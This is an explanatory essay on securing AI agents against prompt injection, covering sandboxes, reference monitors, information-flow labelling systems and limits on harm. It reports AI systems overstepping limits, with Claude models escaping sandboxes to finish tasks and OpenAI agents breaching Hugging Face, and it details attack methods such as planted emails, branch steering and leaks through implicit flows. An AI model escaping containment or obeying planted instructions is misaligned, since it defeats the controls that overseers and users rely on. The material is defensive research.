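| Block workstations from the database | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The 0.47 figure is an unreliable estimate of the real chance of a break-in because it comes from CVSS labels and an administrator's guesses. The order of the repairs is more reliable. Patching the database removes the known risk to it regardless of the other probabilities. Patching the workstations protects the database better than patching the web server does, as long as the probability for the web server's flaw is below 0.72. That probability is estimated at 0.2, which would have to be too low by a factor of more than three to reverse the order.

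The same approach can help with agents even when nobody knows how often an injection succeeds. Suppose a stranger who has taken control of Petra's assistant could steal the staff records 80% of the time and her mail 40% of the time. If an injection gives the stranger control with probability s, the two paths have probabilities of 0.8s and 0.4s. The path to the staff records is twice as likely as the path to her mail, whatever s is.

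However, the unknown rate, s, matters when the company compares one of these paths with an attack that does not involve the model. If there is a 2% chance that someone uses a stolen password to take the staff records, the injection path is more likely only when s is above 2.5%. Published rates for 2026 models include some below 2.5% and some above it, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts.

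To estimate the chance of a theft this year, the company would also need to know how many people will try and how hard, which no test of the model can measure. But blocking internal addresses would close this path at any value of s.

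## Limiting what a manipulated model can reach

A block on internal addresses works however often prompt injection succeeds, because it is enforced outside the model. Engineers can protect an agent's other actions in the same way, by assuming that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output and building the rest of the system to limit the damage.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out the principles behind this approach, which are much older than language models. An operating system treats every program as potentially hostile and checks its requests, and the paper proposes treating the model the same way. The same checks then apply whether a bad request results from a planted email, a mistake or the model's own goals.

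### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

A reference monitor checks requested actions from outside the model. It can be as simple as ScopeGate, the control for payments, or it can have several parts, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy that handles all outgoing network traffic.

Complete mediation means that there is no way around the monitor. If Petra's company checks every address that her assistant's web tool opens, but the assistant also has a command line with network access, the check achieves little. The monitor must also cover indirect routes, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

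The trusted computing base is the set of components on which every guarantee depends. For an agent, it consists of the operating system, the isolation around the agent, the policy and the monitor, but not the model or most tools. Engineers try to keep it small because any mistake in it can break a guarantee, as when an early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". It also has to withstand attacks by the model, which can send it any request.

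If a second language model decides which actions to allow, that model joins the trusted computing base. The guarantee then depends on a component that nobody can fully predict and that an attacker may also be able to manipulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends explicit rules. Tightening a correctly enforced set of rules also never permits an action that was previously forbidden, whereas retraining a model could.

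Writing the rules is the hard part. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but people give an agent new tasks in ordinary language. A company may want the rule "do not share sensitive data", while its monitor receives only file names, addresses and commands. The paper calls this a semantic gap, and much of the work on agent security is aimed at giving the monitor enough information to close it.

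### Sandboxes and withheld tools

A sandbox applies the principle of least privilege by isolating a program so that it can reach only certain files, network addresses and other resources. For example, a sandbox that kept the coding agent Amp from reaching its own settings file would have stopped it from approving an attacker's commands.

However, a sandbox controls only what an agent can reach, not how the agent uses that access. A stranger could still use Petra's assistant to steal her mail in any sandbox that gives the assistant the access it needs to do its job.

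Developers can limit what a manipulated model can reach by giving an agent each tool only when it needs it. Iyer and Suresh Babu built a system that does this, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, described in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026). At each step, the system identifies which tools lead towards the goal and hides the rest. It also hides any tool that changes something until the required authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient for an email, is on record. An agent that is summarising an email never sees the tool for sending one, so it can't call that tool if a planted instruction tells it to forward the message.

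The system scores each possible route to the goal as

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible action 4. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to risk. With λ = 0.5, a single irreversible action scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which beats a safe route of four steps. The system then picks the dangerous route, finds that it has no authorisation for it, and gets stuck. With λ = 2, the dangerous action scores 9, so the safe route wins. In tests with λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. With λ = 2, none did.

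Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the system on their own benchmark, RiskGate, which has 100 simulated tools. They compared it with an earlier filter that also shows only the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk. The tests covered three Claude models, three Amazon Nova models and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model made the attacker's call in 25% of 240 trials with the earlier filter, but never with the new system. Every model still completed all the tasks that needed an authorised action, using about 17% more tokens on average.

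Seven very different models all scored exactly 25%, which is suspicious. The test forced models to choose a tool wherever their interface allowed it, and the earlier filter often showed them only one or two tools. The 25% is therefore probably the share of tasks in which the filter exposed the dangerous tool, and is weak evidence of how easily the models can be manipulated. The zero result is more informative, because no model can call a tool that the software will not run.

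That guarantee holds only if the software rejects calls to hidden tools and outside content can never create an authorisation. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if an attacker can forge one. In their benchmark, reading an email also counts as approval to delete it, a loose standard that few people would accept for their own mailbox. And once the agent has legitimate access to a tool, the system doesn't check whether text from a stranger determined the recipient or the amount.

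### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets what each program may do, and the programs cannot change that policy. Ji and colleagues applied this to agents in SEAgent. The system labels each tool by what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, whether its results are private, and whether they are trustworthy. It also keeps a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to one another during the task.

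A rule can therefore refer to the whole sequence of steps that led to an action. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows a result from an untrusted outside source. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 74 tools for office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Planted instructions succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the unprotected agent's failure rate ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent reduced it to zero.

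They measured the effect on ordinary work with a third benchmark, API-Bank:

| Tools needed | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged | Time, unprotected | Time, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 10.80 s | 9.00 s |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 10.43 s | 11.16 s |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 15.54 s | 12.79 s |

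These results cover requests the agent could complete in one round. For longer conversations, SEAgent clears the agent's context after each round and uses another language model to retrieve whatever the next round needs. With this memory switched on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Tasks with one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83.

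The guarantee depends heavily on the labels, which OpenAI's o1 model proposed and people corrected. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so a mislabelled dangerous tool can get through. In both of the wrongly flagged tasks, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would also let a stranger's text influence health records.

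Petra's errand has the same structure. Her assistant reads an outsider's email and then changes her calendar. If her company rates calendar changes as moderately sensitive, SEAgent's rule forbids the errand.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together:

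1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
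5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy.

A planted instruction can reach the quarantined model but cannot add a step to the program, because the planner has already written it.

The planner therefore has to anticipate what the agent will find. Petra's planner writes the program without having read the supplier's email, so it must allow for the email containing a link instead of a date. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences, including CaMeL, cannot by themselves handle tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads.

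An attacker who can't change the steps in a plan may still change the values they use. A stranger's email can supply the wrong delivery date or a malicious link, and the program will use it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack called branch steering. If the plan includes switching to another site when a page shows an error, an attacker can fake the error to make the agent take that branch, which is a legitimate part of the plan.

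CaMeL relies on its tags and policies to stop such attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much each layer contributes against attackers who plant misleading data:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's two models, no policy | 25.0% |
| With policies on tagged data | 23.1% |
| With strict tracking | 0% |

Strict tracking also covers implicit flows, in which data determines whether an action happens. Separating the two models stopped about half of these attacks, and adding ordinary policies stopped very few more. Reducing successful attacks to zero required precise policies for the test's tasks. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments.

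The policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this reduction as comparatively modest for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Banking may be an especially hard case because many of its tasks use outside data to decide a payment, which a careful policy restricts.

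Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking, both ordinary software flaws in the trusted computing base. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and anyone who reads "yes" learns that the balance is high. The other gap is in the code that surrounds the interpreter and retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest of the secret.

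Agents that operate a screen are even harder to protect this way. A policy can refer to "send email" because the tool's name identifies the action. A click at a certain position might send an email, delete a file or close a window, and the monitor cannot determine which without interpreting the screen's contents.

### How labels spread

The tags in CaMeL are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses integrity labels, which record whether data comes from a trusted source, and confidentiality labels, which record who may read it.

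When a program combines data, the result must carry all the restrictions of its parts. For inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label of the output is

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that still respects both sides. The output is trusted only if every input is trusted, and a person may read it only if that person may read every input.

In ordinary code, a tracker can often determine that a result depends on only two of ten variables. It can't do this inside a language model, where any word in the context may influence any word of the output. A planted instruction might have no effect on the answer or might determine all of it, and the tracker can't reliably tell which. To be safe, it has to assume that everything in the context affected everything the model wrote.

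The labels then spread quickly. Suppose Petra's assistant reads four things in turn, and Omar is a colleague:

| Added to the context | Who may read this item | Is the model's next output trusted? | Who may read that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra's request | Anyone | Yes | Anyone |
| The supplier's email | Petra and the supplier | No | Petra and the supplier |
| A memo from Omar | Petra and Omar | No | Petra |
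| A public web page | Anyone | No | Petra |

After the third item, the assistant can't write to Omar or the supplier, even to say thank you, or take any action that requires trusted data. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. The labels are still correct, but almost everything carries the strictest one, so the agent can do very little.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to slow this down. When a tool returns data that would restrict the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. This works when the sequence of calls doesn't depend on the data, but not for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". For such requests, a quarantined model can read the variable and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. A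 planted instruction to forward Petra's mail can't fit into a date, though the date may still be wrong.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement, and with o1 it completed 16% more. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, hiding data in variables reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent. Attacks also succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough protection by itself.

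FIDES's guarantee assumes correct labels and policies, and trusted tool descriptions. It deliberately excludes secrets that leak through the choice of action. Garby and colleagues point out that this exclusion makes it hard for a reviewer to tell an intended exception from a real leak.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured both kinds of error in a test with 400 scenarios. In 140 of them, the labelled data did not influence the agent's final action, but FIDES flagged 94 (67%). In another 40, the data influenced the action only indirectly, by affecting which steps the agent took, and FIDES missed 23. In those two groups, the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, raised one false alarm and missed three scenarios. But it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which several sources covered the same topic, while FIDES flagged nine of those. A developer who chooses NeuroTaint for its fewer false alarms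 must also accept its misses, and an attacker needs only one flow that the tracker overlooks.

Garby and colleagues strengthened the guarantee instead. Their small programming language, LLMbda, attaches a label to every value and every conversation with a model. They proved that its programs satisfy a form of non-interference, so secrets can leak into public results only through whether a program finishes. The proof was checked with the proof assistant Lean and covers the interpreter that runs the agent. Programs can also open a separate conversation with a model and discard it afterwards, so one untrusted email doesn't have to restrict everything that follows.

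On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Those two successes don't necessarily contradict the proof, which shows that the labels record every influence within its scope but doesn't show that the policy forbids every harmful action.

### ChainCaps: a summary of two documents

Information-flow systems often give data a general label such as "secret". *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches to the data a list of permitted destinations, called a budget. A destination can be narrow, such as one folder or web addresses that start with a given prefix.

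Suppose Petra asks her assistant to compare a confidential price list with a competitor's public web page. The price list may go only to destinations inside the company, and the public page may go anywhere. ChainCaps calculates the budget of the summary, written B(summary), as

B(summary) = Pass(summarise) ∩ B(price list) ∩ B(web page),

where ∩ keeps only the destinations that appear in every list. Pass(summarise) is the most that the summarising tool may pass on, which in this case is everything.

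| | Petra's screen | Internal mail | Outside mail | Web request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarising tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The assistant can show Petra the summary or send it to her manager. If it tries to email the summary to the supplier, ChainCaps blocks the email because outside mail is not in the budget. Translating or shortening the summary first doesn't change this, because each step can remove destinations but never add one. The final text can therefore go only where every one of its sources could go. This is like Gallo's rule that authority may never grow along a chain of agents, but applied to data.

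ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools, so neither needs changing. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks of their own, with three runs per task:

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed, ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
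| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

All five models completed every harmless task without ChainCaps, but these tasks may have been fairly easy. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per tool call. Like other trackers, ChainCaps assumes that everything in the model's context influences what the model writes, so once the assistant has read the price list, even an email about the weather inherits the restriction. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a separate set of hard but harmless scenarios. Clearing the record between tasks reduced this to 20%.

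Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to compare ChainCaps with simplified versions of two other defences. ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of the attacks recorded with Sonnet 4, and the simplified version of FIDES blocked 16.7%. That version used one general label per value, so the comparison supports destination lists over simple labels but doesn't show whether ChainCaps is better than the full FIDES system.

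The results depend most on the manifests, which are files that describe each tool's sources, destinations and effects. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every harmless task when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written with the help of a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and completed half of the harmless tasks.

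ChainCaps also depends on being able to track how data moves. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved a command line or a script that the agent wrote and ran later. The proxy can monitor the request to run a command, but not necessarily what the command reads or where it sends the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest also monitoring the operating system or the network, which a sandbox can help with.

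### Combining policies before and during a session

ChainCaps acts only when the agent tries to send something. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) propose checking the whole set of tools before the agent starts. Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data the tool handles, whether it sends data outside, and which parts of the network it may run in. Their system combines the policies by taking the strictest value for each property, and does not start the agent if the combined policy contradicts itself.

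It checks the whole set because checking only pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A or B, a second in B or C, and a third in A or C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so a check of the pairs would approve a set of tools that cannot run together without breaking one tool's rules.

The system has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the set handles. In taint mode, less sensitive tools may join in, but sensitive data still can't leave the organisation. Schneider and colleagues applied both to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies:

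| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count combinations, not attacks or completed tasks, and they depend on which tools are in the catalogue. Many of the blocked combinations may never be needed. But the policy for sending email is incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, including the one for web requests, so an assistant like Petra's could not write to anyone under this catalogue. Read literally, the rules would even reject a session with only the email tool, because that tool handles internal data and can send it outside.

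A second check tracks the data during the session. In one of the three worked examples, an agent reads public documents and then looks up employees' salaries. The lookup succeeds but makes the session confidential, so when the agent tries to upload to a cloud service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

ChainCaps would permit an upload of the public documents in that example, as long as they had never been in the model's context with the salaries. Schneider and colleagues' system would block the upload because it keeps one label for the whole session, though a single label is simpler to audit. This difference has less effect in practice because most of what an agent sends is text that the model wrote, and ChainCaps gives all such text the restrictions of the whole context.

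Both systems need accurate descriptions of every tool. A tool's developers are best placed to write them because they know what it does, but they also want it to run without interruptions. Schneider and colleagues suggest that developers write the policies while a central security team sets minimum standards. The system reports which policy blocked a session, so someone can correct a rule that is too strict.

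### Exceptions and approvals

Every company needs some exceptions to its rules. Petra, for example, sometimes needs to send part of a confidential document to a supplier. Declassification permits a specific release of restricted data, and endorsement lets someone treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Both create gaps in the guarantee, so each exception should be as narrow as possible.

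ChainCaps uses single-use tokens, each cryptographically tied to one request and the data behind it, so the agent can't use Petra's approval of one email to send another. SEAgent can ask the user whether to refuse an action, allow it once, or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always allow" saves time, but doing so carelessly creates a permanent exception.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes an automatic check for messages to unknown recipients. The checker receives the outgoing message and every sensitive record that might have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases or coded references that a filter reading only the message would probably miss. The check could allow many harmless messages that strict labels would block, but the checker becomes part of the trusted computing base.

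If a company signs the instructions for its software, an agent can verify where they came from and follow them with fewer restrictions. However, the signature doesn't prove that the instructions are safe.

Ten of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed rely on users to write policies or approve actions. Strict labels add to the "confirmation fatigue" that Costa and colleagues warn about, because each false alarm means another question for the user.

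The prompt also needs to give the user enough detail to judge the request. SEAgent's prompt shows the path the information took and briefly describes the rule it triggered. For Petra's errand, such a prompt could show that the link came from the supplier's email and that the assistant wants to use the page to change her calendar. She could then compare the link's address with the supplier's usual delivery company. If the prompt said only that the assistant wanted to open a web page, she would have almost no basis for deciding.

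## Can the harm an agent causes be bounded?

Sandboxes, data labels and approval prompts all rest on the same idea, that an agent can do only limited harm even when a stranger controls what its model writes. The argument for this has four premises, which come mostly from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*:

1. The model may request any action that its interfaces allow.
2. Every action that affects a protected resource passes a check outside the model before it happens.
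3. Neither the model nor an attacker can alter the check or get around it.
4. The policy behind the check forbids every harmful action and every harmful flow of data.

If the checks are complete and nobody can tamper with them, the agent can do only what the policy permits to protected resources. Any harm it does to them must therefore come from actions, or sequences of actions, that the policy permits. If the policy forbids every harmful action and sequence, the agent cannot harm those resources.

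Few policies for a useful agent will achieve that. A weaker form of the argument is more realistic, where harm remains possible only within P ∩ H and engineers try to make that set small.

The conclusion holds even without the assumption about the model, because a check that stops every forbidden request also stops the few that a well-behaved model makes. The assumption is included so that people writing the policy don't leave a gap in it just because they're sure the model would never use it.

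### Reach, probability and loss

A company that calls its agent's harm "bounded" could mean quite different things:

| Kind of bound | Example for Petra's mail assistant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable actions | It cannot email anyone outside an approved list | Complete checks and a correct list |
| Probability | At most one planted email in 1,000 makes it attempt a forbidden action | Tests that resemble the real attacks |
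| Loss | A bad day costs the company at most €2,000 | Limits on what the agent can do and how often, and a price for each action |

A limit on each action does not by itself limit the total loss. An agent that can pay at most €100 at a time can still lose €1 million over 10,000 payments. If it can make only 20 payments a day, it can lose at most €2,000 a day. For other harms, such as leaking a trade secret, there is no standard way to put an amount on the loss.

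Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. According to the post, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

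If manipulation succeeds with probability s, and L is the most a manipulated agent can lose within its limits, the expected loss per attempt is at most s × L. Better models reduce s, and tighter limits reduce L. A company that doesn't trust any estimate of s can assume it is 1, which makes the bound L.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A robust model may be enough without outside controls. Some current models resist nearly all single attempts at prompt injection, yet under the argument for outside controls, their agents get no more freedom than those running on models that obey every planted email. A company that has paid for a careful model therefore gains no extra freedom for its agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less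 useful.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no hostile web page or email to be suspicious of. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the theft. The exercise tested a single prompt, so its result is not a general failure rate. But a model that scores well on tests with instructions planted in web pages or emails may have no protection against malicious instructions that a user has been tricked into giving it.

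Anthropic's engineers find that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at spotting unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around unwritten restrictions, so this may also be a reason to limit them. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a legitimate task from a user.

Adding a second model as a guard reduces the risk without removing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers prepared separate attacks on the model and its guard, then combined them to get past both.

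These replies show that a robust model doesn't make outside checks unnecessary, but a company can still take into account how good its model is. Relying on the model may be reasonable when the possible harm is a wrong calendar entry. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, which uses a model to judge commands, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate may be acceptable inside a sandbox that protects everything valuable, but it would be alarming if the model were the only protection for a company's customer database.

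### The checks are software too

The second and third premises are claims about code, and code has flaws. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software held up well, but the parts Anthropic's engineers wrote around it failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer to the trust prompt before it processes those files.

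Well-tested software also has many undiscovered flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which many sandboxes depend. One run, which cost $1.2 million, confirmed 948 flaws that let a program with limited rights gain greater ones, at about $1,270 per flaw, and generated patches for them. A sandbox can block access to much of the kernel, so an agent may be unable to reach many of these flaws, but any it can reach might let it escape.

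TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 in earlier versions to nearly 2,000. This is probably because AI systems are finding flaws that were there all along, rather than because the code has become four times worse.

This is a serious problem for attack graphs, because a safety argument needs to establish the most that an attacker can do. A graph of known flaws shows only the least, provided its facts and rules are correct, since adding another flaw never removes a path.

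Analysts can partly make up for this by adding imaginary flaws. For Petra's assistant, they could add the fact "an attacker can get past the address filter" and see which new goals an attacker could reach. If the staff records become reachable, only that filter protects them, and the company might put a password on the internal page. Repeating this for each component would reveal every place where one unknown flaw is enough for an attack to succeed, although finding attacks that need two unknown flaws would take many more runs.

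Engineers can also design for flaws they don't know about. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside that kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

A small chance that the checks fail can matter more than everything the policy permits. Suppose a stranger controls the model for a day. The agent can lose at most L if the checks work and M if they fail, which happens with probability ε. The expected loss is then at most

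(1 − ε) × L + ε × M.

With L = €2,000, M = €5 million and ε = 0.1%, this is about €7,000, of which €5,000 comes from the failure of the checks. Reducing L further would make little difference, so the company should first strengthen the checks or reduce what the agent could reach without them.

### Who benefits from finding flaws faster

The AI systems that find flaws in enforcement software can help attackers as well as defenders. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Disclosing a flaw can help attackers, but the share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month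 fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did no detectable harm, but they don't show that attackers succeeded less often. They also cover a period when the defenders had a better model than most others. That advantage may not last long, since TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects.

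Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 findings, of which its public register listed 7,349. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained, and the register marked only 217 of those (about 4%) as fixed.

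Some findings are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not have enough people to validate everything its models find.

These results don't necessarily contradict Mosk's. He studied large firms with paid security staff, whereas many of Anthropic's reports go to the maintainers of open-source projects. A company whose agent depends on software from both should expect fixes to arrive at very different speeds.

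### Can any sandbox hold a capable model?

A stronger version of the objection is that sufficiently capable agents will always find a way out. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, as OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that enforcement in this case was incomplete, so the incident does not show that containment is ineffective in principle. It adds that explicit rules let people explain why the system allowed an action and check the enforcement against a specification, instead of only testing it with known attacks.

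The reply is logically correct, but it could be made after any escape, because an escape by definition means that some check was missing or broken. A company needs a way to establish beforehand that enforcement is complete. This may be feasible for a small program with one job, such as a filter that compares a recipient with a list. The paper acknowledges that it is much harder when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

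### When an attack looks like a genuine request

Even perfect checks can only enforce the policy they are given. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions.

They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, for example, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. The norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared.

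Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by giving the agent a false fact that would make the action appropriate if it were true. In one example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is the dangerous part because it may be false, but an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals.

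They prove a short theorem about this. Take two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same thing, including the results of any verification. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made up the approval. If p is the probability that the agent pays when it sees this evidence, then

probability of paying the attacker + probability of refusing the genuine claim = p + (1 − p) = 1.

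If an agent sees the same evidence in two situations that require different actions, its probability of acting wrongly must be 50% or more in at least one of them. If it always responds to that evidence in the same way, it is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

The proof assumes that someone has already settled which actions are appropriate, that the attacker can create the second situation using only inputs the attacker controls, and that the agent cannot verify anything that distinguishes the two situations. It does not show that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents become more autonomous. This is plausible, but the "always" in their title depends on that prediction, not on the theorem.

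If the company records approvals in a system that the agent can consult and an attacker can't alter, the two situations look different to the agent and the theorem no longer applies to them. The agent could also ask the head of department. But each method can verify only some claims. A record of approvals would not help the agent check a claim in an email that an important client is about to leave.

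### What the theorem means for fixed rules

The theorem covers any way of turning what an agent observes into a decision, including fixed rules as well as a model's judgement. A rule that refuses every refund has p = 0 and never pays an attacker, but it also refuses every genuine claim. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out limiting the actions an agent can reach, but it shows that an engineer sometimes has to block legitimate work to do so.

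A simple check outside the model may be worse than the model at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones, because it receives less context. Siu and colleagues define an agent's context as the user's request, the earlier steps, the agent's memory, the state of the systems around it, who has logged in, and who may access what. The same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one context and sabotage in another. A check that receives only the command and the file's name cannot distinguish the two, while a model that has read the whole exchange might. However, the check may have access to records that an attacker can't forge.

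When two situations do look the same, the best choice depends on the costs. Suppose a share q of the refund requests that look alike are false, paying a false one costs €500, and refusing a genuine one wastes €5 of someone's time. Paying automatically is cheaper on average if

500q < 5(1 − q),

which means that q has to be below about 1%. But attackers can change q. If they learn that the company pays such requests without asking, they will send more of them.

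### Experiments with a mail assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant in 150 scenarios. In each, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have sent an email. When given ordinary deceptive emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an email in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model then revised its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

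The successful emails mostly contained false claims about what the user had authorised. The assistant had no way to verify these claims, and its instructions were to send email directly when appropriate, without asking. An assistant that could ask the user would probably have done better.

A fixed rule would also have worked in this experiment. If software outside the model had turned off sending whenever the user asked only for a summary, every attack would have failed and nothing the user wanted would have been blocked. The 96.7% figure is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a model's judgement than against fixed rules.

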